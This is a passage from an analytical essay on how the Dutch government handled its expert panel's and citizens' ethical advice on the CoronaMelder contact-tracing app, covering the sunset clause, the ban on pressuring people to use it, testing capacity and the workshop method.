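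CoronaMelder could meet this milder demand. The GGD confirmed each infection before any warnings went out, established the date of first symptoms and wrote the advice that came with an alert, and experts could adjust the threshold. But these human judgements concerned the infected person or the general rules, not the individual contact who received the alert. Checking each contact would have required something like the central register in ECP's second example from April. The panel did not discuss this trade-off, although it recognised elsewhere that a decentralised design limits what the government can do.

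### Ending the app

The panel wanted the app to become generally available only after favourable test results and a positive privacy assessment, and once testing, information, complaints procedures and legislation were in place. Even then, it expected surprises, such as a large data leak or people becoming afraid to go out. It therefore recommended setting dates in advance for evaluations involving stakeholders and politically independent experts. It wanted the information for these evaluations to come from sources such as surveys of users and non-users rather than from extra tracking by the app.

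The panel also wanted a sunset clause. Regular use would end once an effective vaccine or medicine was generally available, or possibly earlier, on a date fixed in advance. After that date, the app would stop working automatically unless the authorities expressly decided to continue. The law should also state who decides to end the app, and the app should stop if the law expired.

The panel did not trust a general promise to stop using the app when the pandemic was over. Establishing that the virus was under control could take a long time, and meanwhile the app would remain useful enough to keep. People might get used to monitoring, which the EDPB had called a "ratchet effect". The panel added that a risk people accept at the peak of a pandemic may no longer be acceptable when infections fall. To keep people from getting used to monitoring, it wanted the government to present the app as a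 means of digital solidarity and to state that it did not want more insight into citizens' behaviour. But this friendly presentation could also make people less wary of the next app.

With a fixed end date, the app ends unless someone decides to extend it. The vaccine criterion is less precise, because someone must still decide when a vaccine is effective and generally available. The EDPB had instead proposed that the app run only until ordinary contact tracing could handle new infections alone. That could happen well before a vaccine, but a new wave could then overwhelm contact tracing again. The panel's clause also set no limit on the number of extensions, so its effectiveness would depend on whether each renewal involved a serious evaluation.

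## What happened to the advice, and how well did the method serve?

On 14 July 2020, the day the expert panel reported, de Jonge met the chairs of the ministry's advisory committee and its two taskforces. According to the Ministerie van VWS, they advised him to launch the app on 1 September and to keep evaluating its effects, including the ethical ones. Two days later he announced that date in a letter, in which he also listed the panel's ten values and promised to use its recommendations in building, introducing and explaining the app.

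He also listed what could still stop the launch: the privacy regulator's advice, the GGD's conditions, the search for a new data centre and the remaining security tests. The citizen session, still a month away, was not on the list, and the launch did not depend on what the citizens said. When they met on 14 August, the app was less than three days from release in the app stores.

The privacy regulator's advice, which arrived on 10 August, then gave the ministry more time than it had planned. The cabinet agreed to delay the national launch until an act on the app was in force, as the Ministerie van VWS told parliament on 28 August. The launch moved to October, more than six weeks after the citizen session. That was little time to redesign an app but enough to change rules, instructions and publicity.

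### The act and the ban on pressure

The panel had little influence on the app's legal basis. The government had put rules on the app into a wider bill on covid measures. In mid-June, before the panel first met, it learned that the Council of State, which advises on bills, wanted the app removed from that bill. In August both the privacy regulator and the advisory committee pressed for an explicit basis in law, and a separate bill, the *Tijdelijke wet notificatieapplicatie covid-19*, went to parliament on 21 August. Until the act took effect, the app relied on users' explicit consent as its legal ground. According to the Dutch government, the regulator did not favour this ground but did not rule it out.

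The bill forbids anyone from requiring another person to use the app or a comparable digital tool. The government interpreted this broadly. An employer may not ask staff whether they have the app or have received an alert, and may not install the app on their work phones. A company may not ask a temp agency to send only people who have not received an alert. Offenders risk a fine or up to six months' detention, although the bar association had considered three months enough.

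Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, wanted the act to say explicitly that nobody may favour or disadvantage people for using or not using the app. The government replied that the ban on obliging people to use the app already covered this. But a judge might interpret "oblige" more narrowly than the ministers did, and decide that it doesn't cover offering app users a free drink on a terrace.

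The panel had also wanted a way for people to complain. The advisory committee asked for a place to report misuse on 20 August, and the health inspectorate had set one up by 28 August. The inspectorate investigates complaints about health care and youth care itself and passes others to the responsible supervisor, usually the municipality if the incident happened in a public place. At the start of September the government knew of no concrete cases of misuse.

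The ministry itself then provided one, or something close to it. In *Memorie van antwoord*, his reply to the Senate of 18 September, De Jonge (2020) admitted that his officials had suggested to meal delivery companies that they ask their staff to download the app. He wrote that the ministry should not have done this, because employers have authority over their staff. A check of all such emails found two more that did not stress enough that use was voluntary, one sent to the motoring organisation ANWB on 10 July and the other to the postal company PostNL on 14 August, the day the citizens met. The act was not yet in force, and even under the act nobody could have prosecuted the ministry, because the Dutch state is immune from prosecution.

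In the same reply, de Jonge addressed how far employers or schools could go in repeating the moral appeal to use the app, which the panel had allowed without specifying a limit. He considered general promotion, such as posters and leaflets, acceptable as long as the organisation made clear that use was voluntary and did not ask people individually.

In one case, the government used one of the panel's values, voluntary use, to reject a measure that served another, inclusiveness. The panel had suggested subsidised smartphones for people on low incomes. When members of parliament asked about providing phones, the government called the idea sympathetic but rejected it because voluntary use left no room for any form of temptation. This stretches the argument, which better fits a discount that rewards people for a choice they might not otherwise make. A suitable phone would have made it possible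 for people to use the app, and the government could have offered phones without requiring anyone to install it. The government's estimate that the app would run on more than 90% of the phones in use was a better argument, but the panel was worried about the people without a suitable phone.

### Testing and the GGD

In July the ministry had planned to try out the app in Twente and in Rotterdam, where there were more infections. In the end the trial covered five regions with about 2.4 million inhabitants, but not Rotterdam. In the first two weeks, users reported only eight infections through the app, yet 412 people who booked a test told the GGD that they had received an alert. That is about 50 people per reported infection, which the ministry considered high. Nobody could check the claims, because the app does not reveal who has received an alert. An alert came with advice to get tested even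 without symptoms, so some people may have had a reason to claim one.

The consultancy Berenschot studied what the app meant for the GGD. Between 20 and 26 August, the number of tests in the five regions rose by 53.7% to 22,900, compared with 29.8% in the rest of the country, according to the Ministerie van VWS. If tests in the five regions had also risen by 29.8%, they would have carried out about 19,300. The 412 people who reported an alert make up only about 12% of the 3,600 extra tests. This supports the ministry's view that publicity about the virus and the app had more effect than the alerts.

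Berenschot also found that some regional services felt they were losing control over contact tracing, and that some wrongly expected the app to help them find clusters of infection. ECP had already noted in April that a decentralised app would give the government no such overview. A workshop can clear up this kind of misunderstanding if contact tracers take part.

The ministry came furthest from meeting the condition on testing. In the trial regions, users without symptoms could get a test seven days after the risky contact, as the advisory committee had urged, but Berenschot found no broad support for this within the GGD. The services worried about their capacity, and their booking systems could not schedule appointments that far ahead. By mid-September the laboratories were short of capacity, and De Jonge was asking people without symptoms to stay away from the test sites unless they belonged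 to one of three research groups.

The ministry's solution was for the app to give whatever advice the general guidelines contained at launch. This treated app users and other contacts alike, but it did not guarantee people with false alerts the quick test the panel had considered important.

### Evaluation and the end date

The ministry set up a continuous evaluation on the advice of its advisory committee and both taskforces. It covered downloads, use of the app, whether people followed the advice, the effect on infections, and unintended effects such as carelessness about other measures. The data came from surveys, the GGD and the app's server, with no extra tracking of users, as the panel had wanted.

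About 500,000 people downloaded the app on the first day, and downloads had reached 1.2 million by mid-September. That is about 7% of the population, although some of these people will have removed the app. A member of the project team had told a newspaper that the app needed at least 1.7 million users to work well. The Dutch government agreed that models predicted an effect at that level, about 10% of the population, but added that every infection found early was a gain.

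The government would end the app if it made no contribution to finding infected people more widely, quickly and efficiently. The app could hardly fail this standard, because finding a handful of infections would count as a contribution even if the app also sent thousands of people false alerts. Members of parliament asked for concrete figures, for instance on infections or pressure on hospitals, and did not get them. The panel had asked for a stricter standard, under which the benefits had to outweigh the burdens. The government moved slightly towards this in September. On 2 September, its other reasons for ending the app were that the virus no longer threatened to spread or that the app was no longer needed. By 18 September, de Jonge had added unacceptable side effects.

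The privacy regulator had recommended including an evaluation clause in the act. The government saw no need for one in a temporary act, though it welcomed the idea of including the app in a later independent evaluation of its pandemic policy. The panel had wanted fixed dates and politically independent experts, but the act required neither.

The sunset clause came closer to the panel's advice. The act would lapse after six months, which the government had shortened from twelve on the advice of the Council of State. The government could extend it by at most two months at a time and had to put each extension before both houses of parliament first. When the act lapsed, the app would disappear from the app stores and the ministry would dismantle the server. Unlike the panel, the government did not tie the end to a vaccine.

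Like the panel's clause, the act set no limit on the number of extensions. It was still the app's legal basis on 7 July 2021, when the Health Council (Gezondheidsraad), which advises the government on health science, published its advice on such apps, *Verantwoorde inzet van apps voor publieke gezondheid* (2021). Counting from the app's launch the previous October, this required at least two extensions under the bill. The short terms gave parliament regular chances to stop the app, but the act did not require a fresh evaluation for each extension.

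### The government's answer to the trial

The government's only known response to the citizens is in its answers of 2 September to parliament's 288 questions on the bill. Members of the SGP, a small Protestant party, asked why the government had written so much about technology and privacy and so little about the app's wider social impact. The government pointed to the ethical trial, in which experts and citizens had discussed the effects on society. It wrote that the main points were that use should be voluntary and that people install the app out of solidarity, to be able to warn others. In another answer, it listed voluntary use, privacy and the app being temporary as important conditions for citizens.

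These points are the closest thing to published results of the citizen session, but they do not separate what the citizens said from what the panel wrote, and all of them were already in the panel's report. The government did not name any action option from the session or any decision it had changed because of the session.

The SGP also asked how the government had used the panel's recommendations. The government named the legal protection of free choice, the monitoring of social impact and several accessibility measures, such as tests with many groups of users. It added that the remaining recommendations were mainly about accessibility. This summary was narrow, because the panel had also recommended financial help during quarantine, a fair division of responsibility between state and citizen, and independent evaluation.

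In reply to the Party for the Animals, de Jonge cited the trial as evidence that he had considered social values as well as technology. The trial helped him defend the app in parliament, regardless of how much it had changed in practice.

### Asking whether to have an app

By the time the citizens met, politicians had long been assuming that an app could be useful. According to Ministerie van VWS's *Feitenreconstructie Tijdlijn* (2021), 149 members of the 150-seat lower house voted on 8 April for a motion that such apps could help control the virus, provided they were proportionate and respected privacy law. The Outbreak Management Team had given its advice only two days earlier. A workshop about how to use an app gives participants little reason to reopen such a decision, and may make it look more settled than it is.

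Defenders of the method can reply that "not" remains a possible answer and that others were asking whether to use an app at all. The expert panel discussed necessity, and parliament and the privacy regulator pressed the government on alternatives. But the panel assumed that no less burdensome alternative existed, and the government compared the app only with other ways of recording contacts. A paper diary would require train passengers to ask the people sitting near them for their names, and an app that tracked locations would invade privacy more. The comparison is sensible for tools that reach strangers, but it leaves out the option of spending the same effort on tests and contact tracers. GroenLinks, the green party, feared that high hopes for technology would lead to too little investment in people.

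The Senate wanted a better basis for such decisions and asked for a framework to assess health apps. De Jonge passed the request to the Gezondheidsraad, which advised the government to ask first whether it should intervene at all. It explained that a measure against infectious disease can restrict people's freedom without benefiting them personally, so the government has to show that the measure is effective, necessary, proportionate and fair. The special risks of apps, such as users finding it hard to understand how they work, come up only after that.

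A later government framework, the *Toetsingskader Ingebruikname Technologie bij Infectieziektebestrijding*, turns this into questions for policymakers. It has five phases, from deciding to deploy a technology to withdrawing it, and uses the same ten values in each. In the first phase, officials ask what the goal is, which solutions already exist, what happens to people who do not use the technology, and whether they have listened to opponents. They also ask how sensitive and specific the solution must be. If the ministry had set a minimum before the Bluetooth test in Vught, parliament could have compared the 73% result with it.

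The framework and the Guidance Ethics Approach differ in where the values come from. The framework's makers drew up a first list from literature and interviews, put it to between 45 and 69 experts in each of three rounds, and also held a public round with residents. The resulting list includes the environment, which was not among the CoronaMelder panel's ten values. Participants in a Guidance Ethics workshop start without a list. A fixed list makes it harder to forget a value, and officials can use it within days of an outbreak. But they can also fill it in at their desks, and the questions set no standard that an app must meet, so a minister who wants one can answer them all and still go ahead.

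The framework would have been most useful in early April 2020, before the minister asked developers for proposals. Workshop participants need a concrete design to discuss, so a workshop could have followed within weeks, when ECP first offered to hold one.

### Timing, participants and independence

The ministry did involve the public early in other ways. From the start of development, it tested the app's screens every week, and hundreds of people took part. More than 350 designers sent in suggestions online. The public could therefore help decide the app's appearance months before the citizen session on its possible effects on society. The Gezondheidsraad later recommended considering ethical questions early in development, when changes are still easy to make.

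The late date did less harm to the parts of the method that concern the app's surroundings and use. The bill went to parliament a week after the session and the publicity campaign had not started, so citizens could still have influenced both. Without their report, it is impossible to tell whether they did.

It is also fair to object that a small, invited group cannot speak for the Dutch public, but the ministry had surveys to measure opinion. In the July field test, 83% of users were positive about the app and 1% were negative, according to the Ministerie van VWS. Such figures give little indication of what the critics would want to change. Organisers can learn that from a workshop of twenty people, provided that some of them are critics, but it is unknown whether any critics attended the citizen session.

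The lack of any duty to respond is harder to defend. The method relies on a sponsor who tells participants what will happen with their results, but the organisers promised only to send the ministry a report. Parliament had more power, because its members could put written questions to the government about the trial and get written answers, however brief. Without those questions, there might have been no public response at all. A simple remedy would be for the organisation that commissions a workshop to promise beforehand that it will publish the action options and say which it accepts, which it rejects and why.

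Verbeek's position was another problem. He had helped to develop the method, led both parts of the trial and sat on the behavioural taskforce. On the day his panel reported, the taskforce's chair advised the minister to launch the app. Verbeek's roles gave him access to the builders and knowledge of the project, and the panel had five other members. There is no sign that he softened its conclusions, and its report contains demands that were inconvenient for the ministry. But he had an interest in showing that the method worked, and he belonged to a taskforce that was supporting the project. An outside chair for the citizen session would have removed much of the doubt about his impartiality with little extra effort.

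### What the method does well

The events of August and September support one of the method's main ideas, that people should look at rules and behaviour as well as code. The app had technical faults. For instance, some phones did not update it in the background, so the ministry advised users to open it every day. But the emails to employers, the shortage of tests and the GGD's mistaken expectations were more serious problems, and an assessment of the software alone would have missed them.

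Working on a concrete object helps people find such problems. Someone who pictures the app in their own workplace may well ask whether a manager is allowed to put it on a work phone, a question that does not come up in a general debate about surveillance. This is also the best argument for inviting people without technical expertise. A meal courier knows how free an employee is to refuse a friendly request from the boss, and a contact tracer knows what happens when worried people call and no tests are available. The restaurant owners and police officers the organisers invited have this kind of knowledge too.

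An open discussion of effects also avoids treating such apps as a choice between privacy and health. Parliament asked about much else, including stigma, pressure at work, old phones and the risk that people would get used to surveillance. Several parties worried about dependence on Apple and Google. The Dutch government replied that the companies had no access to users' data and that this dependence was no different from that in other digital services. However, it conceded that it had no technical way to establish whether the companies' published code matched the code on people's phones. More privacy protection within the app would not have solved this, because the companies controlled the system underneath it. The expert panel had no separate value for such dependence, but workshop participants could have raised it as soon as they listed the actors.
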